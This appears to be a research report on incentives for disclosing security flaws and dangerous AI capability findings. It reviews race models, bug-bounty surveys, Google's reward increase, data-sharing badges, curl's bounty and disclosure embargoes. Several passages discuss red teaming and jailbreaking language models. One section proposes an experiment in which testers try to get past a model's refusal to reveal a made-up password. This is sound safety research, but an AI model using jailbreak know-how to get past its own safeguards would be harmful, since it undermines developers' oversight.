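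In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 leaves no chance of disaster, 0.45 leaves a 50% chance, and 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

Averaged over all possible gaps, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. In one example, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, secrecy becomes safer at about the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Early research is usually less decisive because so much depends on luck.

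Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when neither country was far ahead, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme and launched in January 1958. Soviet leaders also exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the Americans would give up. The Americans could not check the claim, believed they were far behind and built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of a large Soviet lead might have prevented the build-up. But they chose these cases to illustrate their model, and nobody can know how the Americans would have reacted to proof.

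Hostility between rivals also affects the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) found that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

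A dangerous capability finding proves that one developer has reached a certain point, but it rarely reveals how far behind its rivals are. A rival that has nearly reached the same point will interpret the finding quite differently from one that is years behind. The calming effect is therefore hard to count on among leading AI developers, which often release models of similar strength within weeks of each other.

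### If everyone were open

Developers might race more slowly if they all shared information continuously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. In its example, which again uses assumed figures, they take 18 months, but would take 69 if they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan shows that they would slow to that pace if each immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the added risk from its own research.

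Gan concedes that real publication is delayed, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results. A single warning also falls far short of this ideal, because rivals learn something about the developer without revealing anything about themselves.

Ding's model leaves out a drawback of secrecy. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research does. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model, it can break an understanding to go slowly and build up a lead before the other firm notices. When the risk of disaster is very low, the firms race anyway. When it is very high, they can sustain restraint even if hidden progress is discovered late. In between, restraint lasts only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough. So a confidential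 channel could protect a developer from rivals trying to catch up, but also make it harder for rivals to trust one another to slow down.

### Free riding

Companies may withhold security information even if sharing it would not lead a competitor to speed up. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to prevent break-ins and can share part of what they learn. In the simplest version, each dollar's worth of information one firm shares saves the other a dollar of its own spending.

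Suppose that, working alone, each firm would spend 10 on security. If each shares half of what it learns, both can spend 6.67 and be just as secure. But if one stops sharing while the other continues, the one that stops spends only 5, because it still benefits from half of the other's work, and the other gets no help and spends 10. Both firms are tempted to stop sharing, so neither shares and each spends 10. Gordon and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium when firms choose how much to share.

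They had some evidence that the problem was real. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry groups that the US government had encouraged companies to form for this purpose. The survey does not show that free riding was the reason, since a company may also keep quiet to protect its reputation.

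Gordon and colleagues' main remedy is to have the sharing group charge each member for the losses other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A member that withholds a useful warning then pays for the damage to others. If everyone behaves well, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. The group would need to verify every loss and know how much each member's spending reduces its risk, which would be difficult for ordinary break-ins and harder for rare AI disasters. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidies for members that share more, government-subsidised insurance, and regulation. But if sharing a finding can prompt rivals to pursue the capability, subsidies for sharing would need a limit, as in Ding's example.

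Gal-Or and Ghose model firms that compete for customers, whereas Gordon and colleagues assumed that a break-in at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other's sales. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, customers trust a firm more when its competitor shares security information with it, so both firms can sell more and have less need to cut prices. Sharing then encourages firms to spend more on security, while in Gordon and colleagues' model it leads them to spend less. Firms whose products are close substitutes share more, as do larger firms, provided that one firm's security spending does not take too many customers from the other.

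The result reverses if sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product, and neither firm shares anything. AI developers could face either situation. A warning about a common jailbreak may make customers trust every chatbot more once the companies have fixed it. But evidence that an unreleased model is unusually good at cyberattacks may persuade customers to wait for it instead of buying from a competitor.

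## Surveys and interviews on why people report flaws

Most of the evidence on what finders say they want comes from ordinary software security, where outsiders have been reporting flaws to companies for decades.

### Money, learning and reputation

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, studied people who look for flaws for bounties. They first advertised on social media, mailing lists and Slack channels, and asked the 56 hunters who responded to list whatever affected their choices. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the 54 factors from those lists. The team probably recruited most of this second group by directly messaging 586 people who had recently published a bug report. They also interviewed 24 hunters from the two surveys.

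The researchers converted the ratings into scores that add up to 1 within each set of factors. If two benefits score *x* and *y*, a hunter who has a preference between them should favor the first with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*).

| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Hunters who listed it, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 42 |
| Learning | 0.170 | 32 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 20 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 4 |
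| Flexible work | 0.095 | 16 |
| Career | 0.091 | 11 |
| Community | 0.071 | 3 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 5 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 14 |
| Non-monetary rewards, such as merchandise | 0.013 | 4 |

On these scores, money beats reputation about 80% of the time but beats learning only 53% of the time.

Credit may matter more to hunters than the low score for reputation suggests. The survey described reputation as platform points, a following and so on. It listed career opportunities, another form of credit, as a separate benefit, and they scored nearly twice as high. Reputation can also lead to money. Five interviewees said it brought them invitations to private programmes, and nine said that companies take hunters less seriously without it. A hunter who wants a reputation mainly because it brings bounties could reasonably rate money first and reputation near the bottom.

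Some interviewees cared less about money. Three were content with a boost to their reputation alone, and five with merchandise. One sought out programmes that don't pay, because flaws are easier to find there.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, ran its own survey in 2019 and got a different result. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) reports that about 40% of respondents said they took part in bug bounties to learn and build a career, 14% for the money and 13% for fun, but warns that the sample was not representative. Akgul and colleagues think such surveys serve mainly as marketing.

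Hunters also value reading published reports more than being allowed to publish their own. Access to other people's reports ranked third among 13 useful features of bounty platforms, but permission to publish mattered little when hunters chose a programme. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned by reading such reports, and four said that hunters could try the same flaw on other companies' systems. This is useful when hunters have permission to test those systems, but attackers can use the reports in the same way.

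### Legal fears and unanswered reports

In 2016, a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed 414 security researchers. It recruited them through the press, social media, industry groups and personal contacts, and acknowledged that this favoured people with experience of disclosure. About half did research independently and 42% for a company, with some overlap.

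The group's report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, shows much less interest in money than the bounty hunters' ratings do. In return for reporting a flaw, 70% of researchers expected communication about it, 53% expected a statement giving them credit, and only 15% expected money. One in five expected nothing, and 14% preferred to stay anonymous.

The two studies don't show that researchers came to care more about money between 2016 and 2023. Even among the better-prepared companies in a parallel survey, fewer than one in five ran a bug bounty, so most researchers had little reason to expect payment, whether or not they wanted it. Akgul and colleagues, by contrast, surveyed people who had chosen to work for bounties.

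The NTIA group also asked what made researchers hesitate before reporting flaws, and 60% said they worried about being threatened with legal action. Most of them evidently reported anyway, since only 4% of the whole sample said they usually kept flaws to themselves. The group concluded that fear of legal action may affect how people disclose a flaw more than whether they disclose it.

HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* suggests that leaving some flaws unreported is much more common. Nearly two-thirds of hackers said they had found bugs and chosen not to report them, though this group may include people who usually report flaws. Threatening legal language on the company's website was a reason for 38%, the lack of an obvious reporting channel for 21%, and a company's failure to respond to earlier reports for 15%. HackerOne sells services that address all three problems, so it benefits from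 high figures.

Akgul and colleagues' results on legal protection seem inconsistent. Only four of the 56 hunters listed a safe harbour as a benefit unprompted, yet the second group rated it fourth. Sixteen interviewees called programmes without one risky, and six said they would not consider them, but legal threats ranked second from last among the challenges of bug hunting. The researchers suggest that hunters may notice a safe harbour mainly when it is missing. People who worry most about lawsuits may also avoid bug hunting, which would make legal threats seem less important in a survey of hunters.

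Poor communication was a more common complaint. In the NTIA survey, 95% of researchers expected a company to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but only 58% had received such a notice. More than a quarter had published a flaw after a company missed a deadline, and another 20% had seriously considered it. However, only 18% of those who expected some timeline thought a company should stick to it whatever the circumstances.

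These answers suggest that a company can prevent some early publication just by keeping the finder informed. Respondents may have been trying to look better, since someone who published to become famous could blame a slow company. But bounty hunters rated poor responsiveness as their biggest challenge, ahead of disappointing rewards. Two of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument over whether it fell within a programme's rules. Another said that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive when a programme is frustrating.

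### People who attack language models

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who red teamed language models in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

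Most interviewees worked on the models in their own time. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, and many were also worried about the harm the technology might do. Some were already professionals, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned social credit from adding something useful to the discussion or getting attention online. One recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen. The interviewees were also careful about attribution, and one insisted that most of the examples in his blog post were other people's work.

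This interviewee also wanted the public and OpenAI's chief executive to understand that the company's safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. A private report would not have served that purpose, however well OpenAI paid or thanked him. He was the only interviewee who recalled receiving a complaint about publicising jailbreaks, and he had received just one.

The interviews by Inie and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because models have since become far more dangerous and developers have started paying for jailbreaks. The study was also of people who shared their results openly, so it was unlikely to find anyone who preferred to report privately.

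More recent interviews were with a more academic group. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, looked for people who had made or used public datasets for red teaming, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry accepted.

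Some participants became interested after seeing users share jailbreaks online. Others wanted to improve testing methods, check models against the European Union's AI Act, or find scalable ways to fix flaws. One started with a red-teaming competition and moved on to larger research projects. He was unenthusiastic about rewriting prompts, which he thought "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

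His attitude suggests a mismatch between what researchers value and what developers need. A developer can act on one working jailbreak, but a machine-learning researcher may see little to publish unless the work produces a new method. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also note that academic red-teaming projects typically stay confidential until publication. A developer might therefore not learn of a flaw until the paper is published, unless the researchers warn it separately. The study excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so it provides little evidence about people who test models for dangerous cyber capabilities.

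### Scientists who share data

Scientists who share data have a similar complaint about credit. In the 2025 State of Open Data survey, which collected more than 4,700 responses from 151 countries, 69.2% of researchers said they received too little credit for sharing data, according to Digital Science's *Longest running study into open research practices shows strong researcher adoption* (2026). Digital Science owns Figshare, a service for publishing data, so it has a commercial interest in data sharing.

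*Open data sharing* (Emery, 2026) describes the credit gap as slightly narrower than in 2020, but the gap was 60% in the 2023 edition of *The State of Open Data*, so it has not narrowed steadily. The gap fits Heesen's point that scientists share raw data unreliably when only papers earn credit. But feeling under-credited doesn't prove that anyone withheld data because of it, and 80.9% of respondents supported open data.

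Support for compulsory data sharing has weakened in some countries. In Australia it fell from 63.2% in 2016 to 27.4% in 2025. Emery attributes such declines to practical difficulties, including unclear guidance and too little help from institutions. Preparing data for others also takes time and expertise.

### What the answers leave out

Hunters gave reputation a low rating in Akgul and colleagues' study. This contradicted several earlier studies, which had inferred from activity on bounty platforms that reputation might matter as much as money. Wachs examined more than 125,000 public vulnerability reports on HackerOne and found that researchers use the platform to advertise their skills. He notes that a public record of hacking well-known companies can substitute for a formal degree, especially for people from developing countries. Hunters may therefore put more effort into their reputations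 than their ratings suggest.

Many people also report flaws without any promise of payment. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, counted nearly 160,000 website flaws reported between 2015 and late 2017 through Open Bug Bounty, a platform that did not pay for them. But a few participants supplied most of the reports, some used automated tools, and the lack of pay seemed to favour quantity over quality. The count is therefore weak evidence that people would spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak without pay. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) offers a better test of how much money matters because it examines how finders responded when pay changed in Google's programme.

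Surveys also miss people who never report anything. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to reach people who wanted to hunt for bugs but never managed to start. Someone who keeps a finding secret for fear of a lawsuit, or sells it to criminals, is unlikely to answer a questionnaire about disclosure.

None of these studies asked finders to weigh credit against the danger of spreading a finding. NTIA's questionnaire let researchers select the worry that criminals would misuse their disclosure, but only as one of several reasons for hesitating. Someone who publishes website flaws for recognition might behave quite differently if they had evidence that a model can help make a weapon.

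### What different finders want

Money matters most to bounty hunters, although they also want to learn and to get prompt answers. Few make a living from bounties. More than half of the 159 hunters in the rating survey spent ten hours a week or less on the work, and several interviewees kept another job because bounty income was irregular. If a developer paid only for a complete universal jailbreak, these hunters would risk weeks of unpaid work.

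Academics mainly need results they can publish, so a long embargo may deter them more than a small bounty attracts them. A PhD student gains much less from being thanked on a company's website than from publishing a paper.

Independent researchers outside bounty programmes are the most likely to put legal safety first. They include people who find flaws by accident and may have no interest in payment or publication. In NTIA's survey, 17% of respondents chose "by accident" to describe how they come across flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work, and that some researchers have been told to redact findings. Longpre and colleagues, who consulted experts on how to report AI flaws, cite legal scholars who consider safe harbours vital to security research.

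Employees are harder to categorise, because their employer usually decides whether a finding leaves the company. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers, recruited through social networks and then through participants' own contacts. Ren and colleagues found that organisational resistance and inertia made red teaming less effective. They also cite earlier research in which raising ethical concerns became a personal risk for employees, and responsible-AI work rarely advanced their careers. For these employees, a manager's support may matter more than a bounty or public thanks.

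## Field experiments and changes in rewards

Companies that raise or abolish bounties, and journals that start to credit something they used to ignore, show how people behave when rewards change.

### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which had hardly changed since 2013. The top posted reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed about the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by Serena Wang and colleagues at Google, covers 957 bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

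After the increase, Google received an average of 48 bugs a month, up from 35, a rise of about 37%. To test whether the higher rewards caused this, the team used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the lines in July. The gap was 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so the higher rewards may not have affected the total. The rise also disappears without the bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme in October 2024. Publicity for that programme may have attracted reports.

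Reports of the most valuable bugs increased much more clearly. Reports of top-tier bugs, which affect Google's most sensitive systems, rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. The gap between the trend lines was 2.3 bugs a month, which is unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028). The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit tripled. Two smaller Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no similar rise.

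Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a reward. It is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the payment. An elasticity of 1 means that 10% more money brings in 10% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
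| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The top-tier estimate is so uncertain because Google had received only about half a dozen top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase. The elasticities also depend on average payments, which rise when people report more valuable bugs, even if the posted rewards stay the same. In the two programmes that kept their old rewards, the average payment still rose by 76%. The table is therefore better evidence that the response was concentrated among valuable bugs than it is of the size of the response.

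The increase in rewards did not bring Google more newcomers each month, but a small group of those who joined after it found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Existing participants also turned to more valuable targets, and the share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme has two kinds of participant. Professionals rely on bounties for much of their income and pursue the highest rewards. Other people come across a flaw while using Google's products, and paying them more makes little difference once the reward makes a report worth writing.

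It is unclear whether anyone reported a flaw that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. People may instead have searched harder. This matters for dangerous AI capabilities because a reward for searching increases the number of people who hold a finding, and any of them might leak it. A reward that only persuaded existing holders to report would not have this drawback.

The effect may also fade. Top-tier and high-merit bugs became less frequent in late 2025, perhaps because participants had found the easier ones. But by then AI tools had spread and other companies had raised their own bounties, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

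### Do finders care about money?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to 2020 to estimate an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme on HackerOne, meaning that doubling a bounty would bring in roughly 10 to 20% more valid reports. The estimate is close to Google's figure for all bugs. It is probably too low, because Sridhar and Ng could not adjust for severity. Serious flaws pay more and are harder to find, which makes high bounties look less effective than they are. HackerOne's programme managers told them that the best hackers respond more to bounty size than beginners do, which fits what happened at Google.

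Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money, but a low elasticity alone doesn't show this. Even a hacker who cares only about money can't report twice as many flaws when the price doubles if there aren't that many left to find. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that the rate of discovery falls after launch roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. The rate at ten weeks is therefore about 40% of the rate at one week.

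Sridhar and Ng's data also allow an indirect test of whether hackers want credit. Hackers who want fame should prefer to report flaws in famous companies' software, but a company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Famous companies may have better security and so fewer flaws to find, which would make the effect of fame look smaller than it is. HackerOne has also reported that hackers become much more active in a programme once the company starts publishing the flaws they find. The hackers could be looking for credit or for examples to learn from.

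Higher rewards at one company can also draw researchers away from another. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes drew researchers away from older ones, although Sridhar and Ng, with more data, found no significant effect. Google's productive newcomers had not come from its other programmes, so some may have left a competitor's. If the same jailbreaks work on the competitor's models, this does little harm as long as someone passes the reports on to the competitor.

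Not every extra report makes people safer. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a report is worth most if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the company did. They roughly gauged how likely that is by how often people independently rediscovered the same flaw. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox that most people use, about 9% of reported flaws were later reported by somebody else.

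### Credit without money

The best field evidence on credit alone comes from scientific journals. In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began offering a badge, printed at the top of a paper, to authors who put their data in a public repository. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, compared the journal with four other psychology journals that had no badges. Before the change, 2.5% of papers in *Psychological Science* reported open data. Afterwards the share averaged 22.8%, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other journals, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

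A randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, by contrast, found no evidence that badges increased data sharing. For *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) emailed researchers with 160 papers under review about sharing their data, and offered half of them a badge for doing so. After exclusions, researchers shared data for 2 of the 57 papers in the badge group and 2 of the 54 in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 9.0.

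The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The team wanted 171 papers in each group but recruited only 80, and then lost more to rejection and withdrawal. Even so, a result of 2 in 57 would be surprising if the true rate of sharing were above about 12%. The trial could have missed a doubling of the sharing rate at *BMJ Open*, but the badge probably did not have as large an effect there as Kidwell and colleagues reported.

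Several things could explain the difference. According to Hilda Bastian, *Psychological Science* made four other changes in 2014, so the badges may not be the only cause of its results. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* describes her criticism as reasonable. Medical researchers also have to protect patients' confidentiality, and 56% of the papers in each group of the trial offered data only on request.

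The two studies also tested different things. Readers of *Psychological Science* saw badges on other people's papers, and authors may gradually have come to think of sharing as normal, whereas *BMJ Open* authors received a private offer by email. Randomising individual authors rules out many other explanations, but it can't detect an effect that depends on a whole community seeing who gets credit. The evidence that badges work in general is weak. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues reported that badges at *Biostatistics* were associated with a 7.6% increase in data sharing and had no apparent effect on code sharing.

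Badges may do more for the quality of what people share. At *Psychological Science*, all 46 papers with a badge had data in the promised place, compared with only 39% of the 18 papers that claimed to have open data but had no badge. Of the datasets from papers with badges, 83% looked complete. However, journals had checked only that the data were accessible, not that they supported the results. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of the field, describes a later attempt to reproduce the results of 25 papers with badges. The researchers succeeded for nine papers without the authors' help and for six more with it. Credit for reporting a jailbreak could have the same weakness if finders earned it just by filing a form, even when a developer couldn't reproduce the problem.

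Citations are a more valuable reward than a badge, since they count towards jobs and promotion. Papers with open data may attract more citations because other scientists reuse the data. But comparing the citations of papers with and without open data can't show that sharing caused the difference. Well-funded teams with careful methods may be more likely both to share data and to write influential papers, and authors may choose to share the data they are proudest of. A better test would use a rule that required some authors to share from a certain date. Dangerous findings add another problem, because a reward that depends on other people using the material grows as the material spreads.

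### The end of curl's bounty

Rewards can also attract worthless reports. curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. According to *The pressure* and earlier blog posts by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, its bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026. The share of reports that were correct fell from over 15% in the programme's earlier years to under 5% in 2025, largely because people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

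On these figures, a confirmed vulnerability earned about $1,150 on average. A report with a 5% chance of success was therefore worth about $57 to the sender, a good return for a few minutes with a chatbot. The maintainers needed far longer to disprove it. LWN, a news site about free software, lists the remedies Stenberg tried. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped a little. He rejected the idea of charging a fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people with genuine findings.

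curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Money was not a complete explanation for the flood, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and had no such surge. Reports dropped sharply in February, but curl had left HackerOne at the same time, so either change could have been responsible. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty.

Reports then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them were correct (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Abolishing the bounty may not explain this, even if it could have driven away time-wasters and left the serious researchers. When someone asked on social media what curl had done differently, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

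Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other autumn posts that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as in the almost seven years it paid for them. AI had made flaws so easy to find that people looked for them without pay. Nobody has surveyed these reporters, so it is unclear what they wanted instead. They could still get some credit, because the advisory curl publishes for each confirmed flaw links to the original report.

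Good reports also burdened curl's maintainers. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders will help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. A large number of reports can therefore make it harder to keep any one of them secret, even if every finder follows the rules. AI developers could have the same problem if automated tools start producing many jailbreaks, although a company with paid staff can handle more reports than curl can.

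### Behaviour compared with surveys

Bounty hunters in surveys rated money as the main benefit of their work, but in the field, higher pay only slightly increases the total number of reports. These findings can both be true if most participants work part-time and report whatever they can find, while a few professionals choose targets by the size of the bounty.

Most scientists say they get too little credit for sharing data, but a badge did not persuade many researchers to share theirs at *BMJ Open*. These scientists may want sharing to count towards promotion or funding, which no journal can offer. A line of thanks on a developer's website is closer to a badge than to a promotion, so it probably wouldn't encourage much sharing.

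### An experiment on credit for AI findings

None of these studies varied the credit that people get for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. An experiment could vary it fairly safely by using harmless stand-ins for those capabilities. A developer would train a test model to refuse a harmless request, such as revealing a made-up password, and invite outside testers to get past the safeguard. All testers would receive the same payment for a valid report. Beyond that, some groups would get only private thanks, while others would also get a dated certificate showing that they reported the flaw first and the right to publish under their own names after it was fixed.

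The developer would host the model, so it could see from its logs when each tester first succeeded. The experimenters could then measure how many successful testers never reported their success, how long the others waited to report, and how many told someone else first. Bounty records can't provide this information. A third set of groups could get a larger payment and no public credit, which would show how much money it takes to replace recognition.

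If half of successful testers report promptly without public credit, an experiment would need about 170 successful testers in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. That is feasible for a large company, since Google's programme had 487 successful participants in two years. Assigning whole groups to each arm would require more people, but the badge studies suggest that it would be worthwhile, because credit may work partly by being visible to others.

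The experiment could show whether people who are promised credit later are willing to stay quiet in the meantime. It couldn't show whether public credit leads rival developers to speed up their research. Testers would also know that a made-up password couldn't hurt anyone, so they might be more careful with a real weapons-related finding, or more eager to be known for it.

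## Records of disclosure deadlines, embargoes and later attacks in software security

Software security has long offered people who find flaws credit later if they keep quiet at first, which is the arrangement such an experiment would test. There are decades of records of how fast companies fixed flaws, which secrets leaked and what attackers did afterwards.

### From report to advisory

After a finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw. The vendor, the finder and any coordinator then agree on a release date, and engineers write and test a fix under embargo.

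Companies that package the software for users often get the fix early. Early access matters a lot for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project releases only source code, and that most users get PHP through distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. If the distributors learned of a flaw only on release day, their users would have no fix until the distributors had prepared one.

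The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers that, on the day of disclosure, they should release the fixed version first, then publish the advisory (the public notice of the flaw), then announce it widely. It also tells them to credit the person who reported the flaw. Most published flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in public databases, and the entry can name the finder. In the entry for a PHP flaw published in May 2026, CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists Aleksey Solovev of the firm Positive Technologies as the finder and Tim Düsterhus as the developer of the fix.

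### Deadlines and the speed of fixes

Without a deadline, a vendor can leave a flaw unpatched for as long as nobody seems to be attacking it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors act, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They found that among vendors that had not yet released a patch, disclosure made a release nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant daily chance of finishing, this would cut an average wait of 60 days to about 25. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

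The raw data seem to show the opposite. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the team's records for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those known only to the vendor. But this may be because finders take the worst flaws to vendors privately, and vendors fix severe flaws faster in any case. Arora and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because they controlled for severity, though they could not control for everything that leads a finder to publish.

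They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. CERT/CC may have had better contacts at the vendors, or its analysis may have made reports more useful. It may also have received more convincing reports to begin with.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has set vendors a 90-day disclosure deadline since 2014. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that the team reported under the deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, and only one flaw in 2021 went past both the deadline and a 14-day grace period. These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Most of the flaws were also in products from companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google, which can afford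 large security teams.

Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline but changed its other rules several times. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default before publishing, even if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner. Its manager, Tim Willis, called this change "simple, consistent and fair" in ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The next year it added time for users to install fixes, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Under the current rule, if a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details.

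Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced which vendor and product a flaw affects within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) explained that a vendor's fix often takes a long time to reach the companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. An early notice tells those companies to expect a fix. The Record reported that the notices leave out technical details and anything else that Project Zero thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. The policy was still in use in early November 2026, when the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the early notices, and recent events at PHP give some reason for doubt.

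Those events began with a flaw that nobody had set a deadline for fixing. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a PHP developer found the first signs of it in 2024. The security team worked out several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's code. The work stalled for months because the team decided by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. On 11 August 2026, outsiders showed that an attacker could use it to take over a server, and the fix came out 71 days later. Their proof probably did more to get the flaw fixed than any deadline could have.

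### Three embargoes

The PHP embargo fell apart in its last two days. Two older cases show that this was not a new problem.

| | Spectre and Meltdown | Wi-Fi flaw | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to a vendor | 1 June 2017 | Mid-July 2017 | 11 August 2026 |
| Planned publication | 9 January 2018 | 16 October 2017, after an extension | 22 October 2026 |
| Actual publication | 3 January 2018 | 16 October 2017 | 21 October 2026 |
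| Time from report to publication | 216 days | About 94 days | 71 days |
| Main threat to secrecy | Visible changes to Linux | A quiet early patch | A hint, leaks and an early release |

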